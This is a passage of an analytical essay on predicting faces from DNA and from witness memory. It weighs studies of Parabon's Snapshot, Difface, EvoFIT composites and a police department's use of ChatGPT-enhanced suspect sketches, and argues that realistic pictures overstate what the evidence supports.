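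Predictions are much weaker for intermediate eye colours, such as green and hazel. Sessa and colleagues give an accuracy of around 73 percent for these colours but a sensitivity as low as 1.1 percent, which means that in the worst case the test correctly identifies about one in ninety people who have them. The 73 percent is probably the chance that a person with intermediate eyes gets a higher "intermediate" score than someone without them. People with intermediate eyes can score a little higher than others on that category and still nearly always be classified as having blue or brown eyes.

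Accuracy also falls outside Europe, where geneticists have collected less data. Alshehhi and colleagues describe a study that predicted eye colour with about 70 percent accuracy from degraded samples from Pakistan, and note that people from the Middle East make up 0.08 percent of the main database of genetic associations. Crime-scene DNA is often scarce or damaged. In one study of 63 bones up to 80 years old, analysts recovered all the colour markers from just over half.

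Sex is easier to predict than any colour, because it can be read from the sex chromosomes. Ancestry is easy to predict because thousands of weak clues can be combined to answer one question with few possible answers. Suppose that 60 percent of the gene copies in one population carry a certain letter, against 40 percent in another. A single copy then shifts the odds between the two populations by a factor of only 1.5, and sometimes in the wrong direction. But with two copies each of a hundred such variants, all independent, the typical odds in favour of the right population are about ten million to one.

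Face shape is hard to predict from DNA because it has many dimensions, each of which depends on many genetic variants with small effects. "We can't even do a nose right now," Walsh told The Intercept. Geneticists have linked more than 100 places in the genome to normal variation in faces, according to the review *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, and one study alone found 203 separate signals. Age, nutrition and injury also change a person's face.

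Identical twins look alike, so DNA must contain a great deal of information about the face. Unlike a photograph of a masked man, a DNA sample may contain evidence that nobody yet knows how to read. Many different faces remain plausible for a given sample today, mostly because of that ignorance, and more research should narrow the range.

*Toward DNA-Based facial composites* (2014) describes an early attempt to predict faces from DNA. Geneticists started with the average face for a person's sex and ancestry, then adjusted it for 24 genetic variants known to affect face shape. The adjustments made the predicted faces more distinctive but no more accurate. The geneticists expected the added distinctiveness to reduce false matches. That may be true, since fewer people resemble a distinctive face, but correct matches won't become more common unless the predicted faces also look more like the real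 ones.

### The blind test of Snapshot

Parabon claims that Snapshot "accurately predicts" ancestry, colouring and face shape in people of any ethnic background. The University of North Texas Health Science Center ran the first public blind test. For *Blind Testing and Evaluation of a Comprehensive DNA Phenotyping System*, Wiley, Zeng and colleagues recruited 24 people of varied ancestry, photographed them, and sent Parabon 25 anonymous samples. The university had deliberately mixed two women's DNA to make the extra sample and did not tell the company. Two of the six authors, Ellen Greytak and Steven Armentrout, worked for Parabon.

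Snapshot's predictions of sex and ancestry matched the self-reports of all 24 people, and its freckling predictions matched in 96 percent of cases. Among the 11 Europeans, it was right about skin colour for all 11, eye colour for ten (91 percent) and hair colour for nine (82 percent). With so few people, ten correct out of 11 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 59 percent to nearly 100 percent.

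For the 13 people of other ancestries, Snapshot was right on eye and hair colour every time and on skin colour about 92 percent of the time. The perfect scores show little about how well it reads pigment variants. Wiley and colleagues noted that eye and hair colour are considered fixed, at brown or black, among people of Asian or African American descent, so someone who knew only a person's ancestry could have scored as well on those two traits.

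The report left face shape for a later study. The university's fuller account, *Evaluation of the Parabon® Snapshot™ DNA Phenotyping System*, compared the predicted shapes with standard skull and face measurements for each population. It drew no conclusions because the group was too small, Snapshot's features did not correspond to those anthropologists measure, and anthropologists had too little data. The test never produced an accuracy figure for face shape. Parabon told The Intercept that outsiders could not vet its program because the code is proprietary, and that it leaves peer review to academics.

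### How far a predicted face narrows a search

The best public measurement of what Parabon has not published comes from another research group's paper, *Facial recognition from DNA using face-to-DNA classifiers* (Sero, Zaidi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used DNA and three-dimensional face scans from 3,542 people of European ancestry. They identified 32 places in the genome associated with face shape in some of these people, then tested two ways of matching DNA to faces on others, about 296 in each test.

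Like a DNA portrait, one method predicted a face, using a formula based on the person's sex, age, body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) and genomic background, a finer-grained version of ancestry. The software then ranked all the real faces in the test group by their resemblance to the prediction. The other method estimated features of a person's DNA from the shape of each real face and compared the estimates with the DNA sample, without drawing a face.

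The table shows how often the right person was among the closest 1, 10 or 20 percent of faces.

| Method | Information used | Top 1% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | none | 1.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Predicted face | sex, age, BMI, background | 5.6% | 44.4% | 68.6% |
| Predicted face | the same plus 32 variants | 6.3% | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| Reverse method | sex only | 1.4% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
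| Reverse method | sex, age, BMI, background | 5.3% | 50.2% | 75.5% |
| Reverse method | the same plus 32 variants | 8.9% | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Knowing only someone's sex roughly doubles the chance of finding them in the top tenth of candidates, because it removes about half the candidates. The 32 face variants improved the predicted face's results much less, raising its success in the top tenth from 44 to 48 percent, or about 11 more people out of 296. Sero and colleagues judged that the variants had "failed to improve the results convincingly". The variants helped more in the reverse method.

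Suppose police had a face scan of every adult in a town of 100,000 adults of European ancestry, the culprit was one of them, and the predicted face worked as well as it did in the laboratory. The top tenth of the ranking would contain 10,000 people, with a 48 percent chance that the culprit was among them. Each person on that list would have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of being the culprit, compared with 1 in 100,000 before the search. The top 1 percent would contain 1,000 people, with a 6 percent chance that the culprit was among them.

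The ranking could therefore help a detective decide whom to look at first. It would be a poor way to clear anyone, because ruling out everyone below the top tenth would rule out the culprit more than half the time.

Police would probably do worse than this, because the volunteers had supplied their own age, height and weight. Laboratories can estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, with an average error of about four years in one method, but they can't tell from a stain how much the person weighed recently. When Sero and colleagues left both age and BMI out of the reverse method, its success in the top tenth fell from 56.7 to 38.6 percent. The right person was also always in the group in these tests.

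Results were better for a second set of volunteers, who came from around the world. Predictions made without the face variants placed the right face in the top tenth 66 percent of the time. This task is easier because, in a group with many ancestries, knowing one person's ancestry excludes most of the others. It doesn't help distinguish that person from people of the same ancestry.

Sero and colleagues called it irresponsible to predict faces in real cases without rigorous validation and peer review. They also feared that observers would trust a single image too much, and suggested showing investigators hundreds of real, roughly matching faces to make clear how much those faces vary. No investigators took part in their work, so it offers no evidence that people do trust a single image too much.

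### Why success among ten people says little about a city

Two years earlier, Lippert and colleagues (2017) at the company Human Longevity had reported higher figures in *Identification of individuals by trait prediction using whole-genome sequencing data*. They sequenced the genomes of 1,061 people of diverse ancestry and measured traits such as their faces, voices and height. Their software then correctly matched more than eight in ten people to their genomes in ethnically mixed groups of ten, and five in ten in groups where everyone was African American or everyone was European.

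The geneticist Yaniv Erlich objected that the study had major flaws and that its method did about as well as a much simpler procedure. Offord reported in *Criticism for Craig Venter’s “Face-Prediction” Software* that some of the study's co-authors also doubted that the method could predict a face. In *No major flaws in “Identification of individuals by trait prediction”* (Lippert, Sabatini and colleagues, 2017), the team called Erlich's treatment of the data misleading and stressed that the software also predicted height and biological age.

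Erlich's objection is convincing about faces. According to the study's abstract, predictions for many traits added little beyond ancestry and demographic information. Identification also succeeded far less often when everyone in the group shared an ancestry. Using a group of ten makes modest information look powerful. Knowing a person's sex narrows ten candidates to about five, and knowing which of five age bands the person belongs to narrows those to about one. In a city of 100,000, the same two facts would leave about 10,000 candidates.

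Venkatesaramani, Malin and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images*, tried a similar task with ordinary photographs. They found 126 people who had posted their genomes on a public website and whose photographs were also online. Software estimated each person's sex and hair, eye and skin colour from the photograph, then looked for the genome that fitted best. It picked the right genome up to 25 percent of the time when choosing from about ten, but its success was negligible with more than 100.

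Better photographs would not have changed the result much, because the software's first choice was still usually wrong when the team gave it the true traits instead of estimates. DNA predicts sex and colouring best, so even the well-supported part of a DNA portrait fits a large group of people.

### Difface and the average face

In May 2025, Jiao, Li and colleagues introduced Difface, a diffusion system that predicts faces from DNA, in *De Novo Reconstruction of 3D Human Facial Images from DNA Sequence*. They trained it on DNA and face scans from four-fifths of a group of 9,674 Han Chinese people. For each of the rest, it generated a three-dimensional face from 7,842 genetic variants. Points on the generated faces were on average 3.52 mm from their positions in the scans. Adding the person's sex, age and BMI reduced the error to 2.93 mm. Biometric Update reported in *DNA used to recreate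 3D face images in groundbreaking new investigative technique* that Difface could produce an accurate reconstruction and might help to solve crimes.

Difface's error of 3.52 mm is not much smaller than the typical difference between two people's faces. Wagner, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on “De Novo Reconstruction of 3D Human Facial Images from DNA Sequence”*, measured scans of people of European descent. Two faces chosen at random differed by 5.01 mm on average, or by 3.66 mm after scaling them to the same size. The distance from a face to the group's average face was very close to Difface's error, so a program that ignored the DNA and always drew the average face would have done about as well.

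A companion article, *Moving the Fine Print to the Front Page* (Wagner, Claessens and colleagues, 2025), called Difface only marginally better than a random face, based on the 3.66 mm figure. This was too harsh, because Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026) explained in *Reply to “Comment on ‘De Novo Reconstruction of 3D Human Facial Images’”* that they had kept the faces at their true size, so the fair figure for a random pair is 5.01 mm. Difface is clearly more accurate than a random face, but not clearly more accurate than the average face.

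The companion article also tested a simple formula that used each person's sex, age and BMI but not their DNA. Its predictions, in effect the average face for people of that description, were off by 2.33 mm on scaled faces. Each face was on average 1.63 mm from the most similar other face in the collection, so a prediction's error needs to be smaller than that for it to resemble the right person more than anyone else.

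In their reply, Jiao and colleagues objected that Europeans and Han Chinese differ in how much their faces vary. They added that simple formulas tend to predict faces close to the average, which keeps the error low but loses the features that make a person recognisable. Both points are fair, and the nose example illustrates the second.

A matching test avoids this problem because it measures only how well a method tells people apart. The formula placed the right person in the top tenth 30.5 percent of the time, and Difface did so 23.3 percent of the time. Difface was better at deciding whether a given face and DNA sample belonged together, with an error rate of 27.6 percent against the formula's 32.8 percent. Fingerprint, iris and ordinary face recognition routinely have error rates below 1 percent on that test. The two methods were again tested on different people, so neither is clearly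 better, but a system that uses thousands of genetic variants should easily beat one that uses none.

In their own comparison, Jiao and colleagues gave Difface only age, sex and BMI, without DNA. Its error rose to 7.03 mm, which they took as proof that genetic information was critical. But choosing a stranger's face at random gives a smaller error, 5 mm. The network probably failed because it lacked an input it depended on, so the test doesn't show how much the DNA contributes.

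Even the original 3.52 mm may understate Difface's error. The variants came from an earlier study that found them in 6,968 people and confirmed them in another 2,706. Those 9,674 people are the entire collection, including the fifth of them on whom Jiao and colleagues later tested Difface. The reply stresses that training never used the test group's faces, but the earlier study had already used those faces to choose the variants.

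The strongest evidence for Difface is a small experiment in which ten volunteers saw a generated face and tried to pick out the person it was meant to show from a line-up. They were right 75.6 percent of the time with five faces, 53.3 percent with ten and 51.1 percent with 20, when guessing would have given 20, 10 and 5 percent. The other faces were random, so a volunteer could often rule out half of them by sex. This explains only part of their success, and the rest is hard to reconcile with the software's own matching, which seldom ranked the right person even in the top tenth. Repeating the experiment with line-ups of people of the same sex and similar age and build would settle whether Difface captures anything specific to the individual. Jiao and colleagues now describe it as a scientific tool unsuitable for operational use.

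### What is in a published composite

In a 2020 webinar, Greytak, Parabon's director of bioinformatics, said that software predicts the traits for the company's portraits and a forensic artist shades them. Snapshot can't predict hairstyle, dyed hair, scars, tattoos or weight, so it draws a young adult of normal weight. In the North Texas test, every composite showed a person aged 25 with a BMI of 22. An artist adjusted two that were far off, but only after the university revealed the volunteers' real ages and weights.

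In a finished composite, evidence supports the sex and the hair, eye and skin colour, though intermediate shades are less reliable. The face shape starts from the average for the person's sex and ancestry. Wiley and colleagues describe each report as showing how the predicted face differed from that average, but nobody has published evidence that the differences are right. Age, build and haircut are invented, so a heavy man of 60 would appear as a slim man of 25.

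Parabon gives detectives a confidence measure for each trait along with the picture. The picture cannot show that measure, or an exclusion such as "not blue-eyed", which Parabon counts among its most useful results. The company's website explains exclusion with an example: if 99 percent of brown-eyed people score above 2, a score of 1.5 most likely did not come from a brown-eyed person. This reasoning works only where other eye colours are common. In a population of 1,000 people with 990 brown-eyed members, about ten brown-eyed people and at most ten others would score below 2, so at least half of the people with low scores would still have brown eyes.

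In March 2019, a stranger raped a young woman in Edmonton. He was bundled up against the cold, so she could describe little of him, and police had no witnesses or camera footage. In 2022 they sent his DNA to Parabon, which predicted a man mainly of East African descent with dark skin, hair and eyes and no freckles. The police posted the resulting portrait of a young Black man online, but withdrew it two days later after critics objected that it implicated almost every Black man in the city. Enyinnah Okere, the force's chief operating officer, said he had not adequately considered how broad a description it gave of the Black community.

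One sentence could have stated everything the DNA supported about the suspect, and it would have been obvious how many men fit that description. The portrait instead gave him a particular nose, jaw and brow, which resembled some men in Edmonton more than others for reasons unrelated to the crime.

Parabon said the community had misunderstood the composite's purpose. It also told The Intercept that police had made an arrest and that its prediction had been accurate, but a police spokesman said nobody had been arrested. Parabon kept the picture on its website for nearly two years and removed it only after the police asked.

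In 2020, police went further and tried to run face recognition on a face that Parabon had predicted from DNA, as Wagner and colleagues recount. Face-recognition software generally finds some closest matches whether or not the right person is in the database. Cooper and Farid's unmasked senators show how badly the search can fail even when half of the face is real, and a DNA portrait includes no part of the real face. The search would return people who look like an average 25-year-old of a certain ancestry, and an average of aligned faces can easily resemble somebody. Greytak herself told Wired in 2024 that the system predicts traits such as whether someone's eyes are wider apart than average for their sex and ancestry, and that "there's no way you can get individual identifications from that".

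### Leads and solved cases

One of Parabon's two main arguments against its critics is that Snapshot only generates leads. Detectives must still match a suspect's DNA to the crime scene, so a bad portrait cannot convict anyone by itself. This is a real safeguard, and neither the people misled by the Grok images nor the men they accused had a similar one.

Comparing a suspect's DNA with DNA from the evidence protects people only at the end of an investigation. After Karina Vetrano's murder in New York in 2016, Parabon reportedly told police that the killer was of African descent, and officers collected DNA from hundreds of Black men in the area. They arrived at Chanel Lewis, whom the test could not exclude as the source of a trace of DNA, and a jury convicted him in 2019. His lawyers learned of Parabon's role only because someone in the police department leaked it, and they could not have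 challenged it otherwise. They argue on appeal that police targeted him because of the prediction. The ancestry finding alone, with no portrait, seems to have set off the search, so replacing pictures with words would not remove every danger.

Parabon also cites its record. The company has posted 70 composites online and calls them "the most stringent and authentic performance evaluation possible", because police later identified somebody in those cases. It says many of the cases would have gone unsolved without Snapshot.

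One of its showpieces is the 1992 murder of Lisa Ziegert in Massachusetts. According to Greytak, police used the prediction to cut thousands of names in the case file to about five. They went to the home of one of the men, Gary Schara, who fled and later confessed. But The Intercept found that Schara's wife had given his name to police in 1993 and that investigators had interviewed him several times. The prediction apparently sent them back to a suspect they already had, which was useful and may have ended a 24-year-old case. It isn't evidence that the drawn face looked like him, because sex, ancestry and colouring could have shortened the list just as well.

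The 70 composites are a selected sample, like the brain-scan reconstructions that researchers picked as the best of five. Hundreds of agencies have used Snapshot, but Parabon posts only the portraits that police have already made public, and nobody outside the company knows how accurate the others were. A portrait with the right sex, ancestry and colouring will also look plausible beside almost any mugshot of someone who shares those traits.

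Parabon could test its claim cheaply. It could place each arrested person's photograph among photographs of nine other people of the same sex, ancestry and age, and ask people unfamiliar with the cases to pick the one the composite depicts. People guessing at random would get about seven of the 70 right, and would get 14 or more right in fewer than one in a hundred tests. Neither Parabon nor anyone else appears to have published such a test.

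Mark Shriver, a geneticist at Penn State University, worked with Parabon on the Pentagon contract that led to Snapshot. He says that Snapshot still relies on his research and on data from some 1,000 volunteers, and that he left because the company wanted to sell the system immediately. Parabon replies that the collaboration ended without acrimony and that he never raised his concerns. Shriver also co-authored Sero and colleagues' study, so he is not a neutral judge of his former partner.

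Shriver argues that 1,000 people from many populations are too few to tell individuals apart within any one of them. Parabon told The Intercept that it had "more than 1,000" volunteers, 37 percent of whom describe themselves as white, which suggests several hundred white volunteers. Sero and colleagues studied 3,542 Europeans, yet the variants they found barely improved the predicted face. Parabon says it gets further than academics because it uses principal component analysis, which summarises faces by the main ways in which they vary, but Sero and colleagues used that method too. Shriver's objection stands unless Parabon has far more data than it described or has found variants that larger studies missed.

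Walsh objects to the use of a single image. For years she asked Parabon which variants it used and where she could read about its accuracy, and got no answer. She has called its portraits about as scientific as her son's drawings. The predicted colouring did better than that in the small blind test, but nothing published contradicts her about the shape of the face. Her own tool, which is free and peer-reviewed, gives police a probability for each trait, yet few agencies send her cases. She told The Intercept, "They go off and they pay because they want that singular image."

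Several European countries limit the traits that laboratories may predict from DNA to roughly those the science supports. Germany has allowed police to predict eye, hair and skin colour and age since 2019, and the Netherlands allows the three colours but not face shape. Switzerland permits the same traits as Germany plus ancestry, and its government can add others without further approval from parliament. The United States has no federal law on the subject. Wagner and colleagues searched for professional guidance on predicting facial appearance from the main genetics and forensic societies and found none.

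## Faces built from a witness's memory

A witness who saw an offender knows things about his face that nobody can yet determine from DNA. A *facial composite* is a picture of a suspect's face made from a witness's memory, by an artist or with software. Psychologists have tested composites since the 1970s, far more thoroughly than anyone has tested DNA portraits. One of their experiments comes closest to testing whether a picture misleads people more than the same information in words.

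### How a composite is made

Police publish a composite hoping that someone who knows the offender will recognise him. It only has to be "a likeness good enough to be recognised", in the words of *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging*, not an exact copy.

An interviewer first asks the witness to think back to the scene, picture the face and recall as much as possible without guessing. An artist then draws the face faintly, works out the spacing of the features with the witness and gradually adds detail. But the drawing needs a jaw even if the witness doesn't remember one, so the artist or the witness has to guess its shape.

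Kits let officers who could not draw do the same job. *Race and statistics in facial recognition* dates Identikit, which the Los Angeles police adopted, to 1959, and its British counterpart Photofit to 1970. An operator stacked transparent sheets printed with eyes, noses and mouths, or slotted photographs of them into a frame. Early research found that the kits had too few features to make every face, that operators could not resize the features, and that the dark lines between Photofit's pieces interfered with recognition (Frowd, 2021, *Forensic Facial Composites*).

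Software such as E-FIT and PRO-fit in Britain and FACES in the United States stores far more features, resizes them and blends the joins. Polizei NRW's *Digital phantom images* describes a central police office in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, that works with 6,000 facial templates. But people recognise faces as wholes, and few can say which of forty noses they saw. Witnesses who use a *holistic* system therefore choose between whole faces. EvoFIT, which the psychologist Charlie Frowd helped to develop, is the most thoroughly tested. Joyce and Frowd (2025), in *Drawing the Artist*, describe the current procedure:

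1. The software generates 18 different faces and shows only the inner part of each, from the brows to the mouth.
2. The witness picks the closest match, concentrating on the eyes.
3. The software breeds new faces from the chosen ones, and the witness picks again, until the faces settle on a likeness.
4. The witness adjusts overall qualities such as age and weight with sliders, then the shapes of single features.
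5. The operator adds hair and the rest of the head, and the witness makes final changes.

In Joyce and Frowd's experiment this took between 45 minutes and two hours and 35 minutes.

The method works much like an AI image generator. The software has learned from a database of photographs how faces vary, it starts from random faces, and the witness's choices steer the result. A witness who picks a face for its eyes also picks its nose and mouth, whether or not he remembers them. A composite the witness has approved can therefore contain much invented detail.

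### How often people recognise the face

The standard laboratory test imitates an investigation. A volunteer studies an unfamiliar face, usually for 30 or 60 seconds, and later builds a composite with a trained operator who has not seen the face. Other volunteers, who know the person, then try to name the person from the composite. The *naming rate* is the share who succeed. The experimenters discard the answers of anyone who can't name the person from a real photograph.

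The table gives naming rates from Frowd's review and from *A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015), a combined analysis of 23 studies.

| System | After 3–4 hours | After one or two days |
|---|---|---|
| Photofit | 6.2% | not tested |
| E-FIT | 18.0% (with PRO-fit) | 0% |
| PRO-fit | 18.0% (with E-FIT) | 1.3% |
| FACES | not tested | 3.2% |
| Artist's sketch | 9.2% | 8.1% |
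| EvoFIT, hair and ears blurred | not tested | 25% |
| EvoFIT, hair and ears hidden at first | not tested | 45% |
| EvoFIT, the same with a fuller interview, viewed from the side | not tested | 74% |

The feature systems do much worse after a delay. Volunteers built ten E-FIT composites two days after seeing a face, and nobody named any of them in a hundred attempts. Later studies found an average naming rate of about 5 percent for such systems. Police usually need at least a day or two to arrange for a witness to meet an operator, so the right-hand column is closer to real life. According to Frowd, police also find that people rarely name feature composites in real cases.

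Witnesses usually reproduce the hair and the outline of the head well, but they do worst on the eyes, brows, nose and mouth, which are the features people mainly use to recognise someone they know. For this reason, EvoFIT's designers blurred or hid the hair and ears while a composite was being built. Frowd, Hancock and Carson (2004) reported in *EvoFIT* that people named 10 percent of the composites made with its first versions, against 17 percent of those made with E-FIT, the system the designers hoped to replace.

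Frowd and colleagues' combined analysis found EvoFIT composites more than four times as identifiable as those from feature systems or artists. It covers 6,464 naming attempts but only 432 composites, and all the data came from four British universities where Frowd or his collaborators worked. The analysis left out EFIT-V, a rival holistic system, because only one suitable set of results existed. The EvoFIT rows in the table come from separate experiments with different faces, so the improvement from 25 to 74 percent is only a rough guide to what each change contributed. EvoFIT's advantage over older systems is large enough to hold despite these limitations.

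Joyce and Frowd have since shown that the witness matters too. Ten art students or graduates and ten people without art training each built an EvoFIT composite of an actor from the British soap opera *EastEnders* about a day after seeing the actor's photograph. Twenty fans of the programme named the artists' composites significantly more often than the others, although the artists had used fewer descriptive terms in the interview. The artists may have noticed more of each face.

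People name more composites when they view them from the side, which makes the face look long and thin, or when they watch an animated caricature that exaggerates the face's distinctive features. Both methods distort the face, so a composite can become easier to recognise without looking more like a photograph.

The rate of correct naming doesn't show how the other viewers responded, so Frowd and colleagues also counted wrong names. In one experiment with unusually good composites, viewers gave the right name 67 percent of the time, gave a wrong name about 30 percent of the time, and hardly ever said they did not know. Frowd and colleagues argue that a wrong name may be less harmful than none, because police can investigate the person and rule him out. That is reasonable when the name goes only to a detective, but in the Minneapolis case users on X gave wrong names in public.

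### The same memory in words and in pictures

Naming tests compare one kind of picture with another, but Scott, Tredoux and Nortje (2023) compared pictures with words in *Evaluating the utility of facial identification information*.

Sixteen psychology students at the University of Cape Town acted as witnesses without knowing it. Each spent ten minutes with a man who was supposedly reading tarot cards. After an eight-minute distraction, the student described the man's face from memory and rated it on a checklist of 41 features, then described and rated a second man who was sitting in view. After another break, the student used a holistic system called ID to build composites of the first man from memory and of the second while looking at him. The two men swapped roles between students.

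The researchers then made a third kind of evidence, the *synthetic face*. They asked 72 people to rate 60 computer-made faces on the same checklist and fitted a formula that predicts a face from its ratings. The software then drew a face from each witness's ratings, with no further help from the witness. An AI system does something similar when someone types a description and asks for a portrait. The study produced 32 descriptions, 32 composites and 32 synthetic faces.

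A new group of 167 people judged this evidence online. Each saw an array of 24 photographs, containing one of the two men and 23 others chosen to fit a typical description of him. A description, a composite or a synthetic face appeared beside the array. Participants first removed everyone who did not resemble the evidence, then ranked all 24 faces from least to most likely. Everybody did this with all three kinds of evidence.

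| Evidence | Average score of the right man (24 is best) | Average number of faces kept |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 16.74 | 9.28 |
| Composite | 12.38 | 7.40 |
| Synthetic face | 11.05 | 7.32 |
| Random ordering | 12.50 | |

On average, people ranked the right man about eighth of 24 when they had a description, about thirteenth when they had a composite, and about fourteenth when they had a synthetic face. A random order would have done as well as the composite and better than the synthetic face. Yet people removed more faces when they had a picture, leaving about seven instead of nine. Both differences between words and pictures were statistically significant, but the two kinds of picture did not differ significantly.

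Scott and colleagues did not report how often the right man was among the faces people kept, but the averages allow a rough estimate. People using the composites kept an average of 7.4 of the 24 faces, which would include him 31 percent of the time if they chose at random. They ranked him no better than chance, so the true figure was probably near that. People using the descriptions kept an average of 9.28 faces, which would include him 39 percent of the time at random. They did much better than chance, so they must have kept him more often than that.

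Pictures therefore increased precision and reduced accuracy. Viewers should hesitate to remove anyone based on a composite that carries almost no usable information, but these viewers removed about 17 of the 24. Scott and colleagues suggest that people may take a visual likeness as an "absolute depiction" and search for an exact match. This matches premise 3 of the argument, that viewers take invented details as known.

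They also suggest why the pictures were so inaccurate. A composite has to include a nose even if the witness is unsure of it, and viewers will then rule out people whose noses don't match. Earlier research they cite found that witnesses' descriptions are right more than 80 percent of the time overall, but less than 40 percent of the time for inner features such as the eyes and nose, which make up most of a portrait.

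This study comes closest to testing whether a picture makes people believe more than the evidence supports. It presented information from the same witnesses as either words or a picture, then measured how much viewers ruled out and whether they were right to. Its result agrees with four earlier comparisons, the first from 1981, in which descriptions led to better identification than composites.

Pictures made participants only modestly more ready to exclude people: they removed about two more faces out of 24. Most of the harm came from bad likenesses, not from this greater readiness. Nobody asked the participants how sure they were or whether they believed the details, so the "absolute depiction" explanation for their behavior remains a guess.

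The experiment also used only two target men, both in their early twenties. Pictures worked much less well for one of them, possibly because the ID software could not draw his kind of face. The synthetic faces made from his witnesses' memories scored 9.08, well below chance, while the other man's scored 12.97. The descriptions worked equally well for both men. Better software might therefore narrow the gap, as EvoFIT's naming rates also suggest. The formula behind the synthetic faces was also crude, since it had to learn the effects of 41 ratings from only 60 faces. It used the checklist, while readers saw the witness's own free description, so the two formats did not carry quite the same information.

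Finally, the participants were strangers to both men. Police publish composites for people who know the offender, and those people may overlook a wrong nose when strangers comparing photographs do not. The results apply more directly to a detective sorting through mugshots, or an X user comparing a generated face with a stranger's profile picture, than to a friend of the offender who sees a wanted poster.

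Scott and colleagues propose two improvements. One is to have an image generator fill in the features a witness doesn't remember with the statistically most likely ones. The other is to blur each feature according to how unsure the witness is, which should make the composite more accurate but less precise. Filling in features would probably produce better guesses but would still present them as if the witness had seen them. Blurring would at least show viewers which features to ignore.

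### What realism and belief add

No published experiment appears to have varied how photographic the same composite looks and measured how much people believed it. Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, came closest. Their volunteers built composites with either E-FIT, which makes grey, slightly disjointed faces, or EFIT-V, which makes much more photographic ones. Three people who knew the targets rated each composite's likeness out of ten, giving the EFIT-V faces an average of 5.01 and the E-FIT faces 4.11.

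The two systems also differ in how witnesses build the face, so the experiment can't separate better likeness from better image quality. Pike and colleagues point out that realism could have raised or lowered the scores, since people may expect more of a face that looks like a photograph.

The volunteers who built the faces rated them 6.97 on average, while the judges gave 4.55. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, at 0.19, so a witness's satisfaction gives police little indication of whether people who know the offender will see a likeness. People who had built the more photographic EFIT-V faces were also more satisfied with them, giving 7.28 against 6.65, though those faces may have been better likenesses.

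Building a composite might also damage the witness's memory of the face. Wells, Charman and Olson reported in 2005 that people who had built one were much worse at picking the target out of a line-up afterwards. The effect size was 0.74, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. They suspected that breaking a face into features interferes with remembering it as a whole.

Pike and colleagues tested this under realistic delays. They showed 245 people a film of a staged theft, and two days later asked each to build an E-FIT, build an EFIT-V or only write a description. About three weeks after that, everyone saw a line-up of nine photographs, which included the thief about half the time. When he was there, 65 percent of the E-FIT builders, 73 percent of the EFIT-V builders and 61 percent of those who had only written a description picked him. None of these differences was statistically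 significant, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect less than half the size that Wells and colleagues found. When the thief was absent, 39 percent of participants picked an innocent person, with little difference between the groups.

Other results are mixed. One study found that composites helped memory, though it used short delays, and another, from 2016, found large harm. Wells and colleagues and the 2016 study both used FACES, so the harm may come from that kind of piecemeal software. A meta-analysis of 72 results found no significant effect overall, so building an ordinary composite probably doesn't do much harm to a witness's memory. It is less certain whether studying a fully photographic face does more harm, because a picture that looks like a real person might compete with the memory of one, though the EFIT-V result is mildly reassuring.

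Charman, Gregory and Carlucci reported in 2009 that believing a suspect is guilty can also bias how similar he seems to the composite. This bias can affect police who judge the likeness after arresting a man, and readers of Parabon's gallery of solved cases.

### Goodyear, Arizona

In April 2025 a man tried to grab a young student in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, but she escaped. A few days later the city's police released what looked like a photograph of a man with a thick brown moustache, a hoodie and clear glasses pushed up on his forehead. ABC15's *Goodyear police release AI image of suspect accused of grabbing student* explained that the image did not show a real person and was based on statements from the victim and witnesses.

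Officer Mike Bonasera, who draws the department's suspect sketches, got the idea from a social media trend. The department was using AI to picture its officers as action figures, and he wondered what would happen if he put in one of his drawings instead. "It made my jaw drop," he told McFarland (2025) in *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI for sketches*. The department used the method again to depict a man who fired a shot in November 2025.

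Bonasera still interviews the witness and draws the face by hand. He then has ChatGPT turn the drawing into a realistic picture, which he adjusts while the witness watches. *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025), a summary of a Washington Post report, adds that he finds the detailed images help witnesses clarify features. The picture is finished when the witness says "That's the person". A police spokeswoman told Phoenix New Times (2025) that the AI "just sharpens the final product".

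A pencil drawing has no skin texture and may not show the shape of an eyelid or the colour of an eye. ChatGPT has to fill in these details, as Grok had to fill in the masked agent's mouth. The witness can reject anything that looks wrong, which is an advantage over the Minneapolis images. But someone who never noticed the eyelids has no memory to check them against. Pike and colleagues' volunteers were also much happier with their composites than people who knew the targets were.

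The department tested the method before using it, but the method could not have failed the test. Bonasera and the deputy chief put old sketches of people who had since been arrested into ChatGPT and compared the results with the real suspects. Bonasera called the results "astonishing". The two men knew whose face each picture was supposed to show, and Charman and colleagues would expect that knowledge to make the likeness look better than it is. A fair test would be easy to run, since the department already has the old sketches. It could show some acquaintances of each arrested man the pencil drawing and others the ChatGPT version, and compare how many in each group name him.

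Bonasera's main reason for using AI-generated images is that they attract more attention. He told the Washington Post that if the police post a pencil drawing, "most people are not going to acknowledge it", a remark repeated in PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). The April picture brought in hundreds of messages, far more than sketches usually do, and he said the response was overwhelming for the detectives.

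The argument has merit, because even an excellent sketch is useless if nobody who knows the offender sees it. But attention also brings in wrong names. Suppose that 50,000 people see a picture, 100 of them know the offender, and 8 percent of those recognise him, about the rate for artists' sketches after two days. Police then receive eight correct names. If one in 200 of the other viewers reports somebody who looks similar, police also receive about 250 wrong names. A picture that reaches twice as many people doubles both numbers, which improves the chance that police receive the right name but leaves the proportion of wrong names unchanged. If the realism also makes strangers readier to see a match, that proportion rises.

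Neither picture had led to an arrest when journalists asked in December 2025, and there appear to be no later reports of one. This is weak evidence against the method, because there are only two cases and most composites of any kind don't lead to an arrest.

Each image carries a notice that it is AI-generated and "does not depict a real person". The notice should keep viewers from thinking that police have a photograph of the man, but it doesn't help them judge how much of the picture to believe. The picture is supposed to look like a real person, the suspect, and the notice doesn't show which parts come from the witness and which from ChatGPT.

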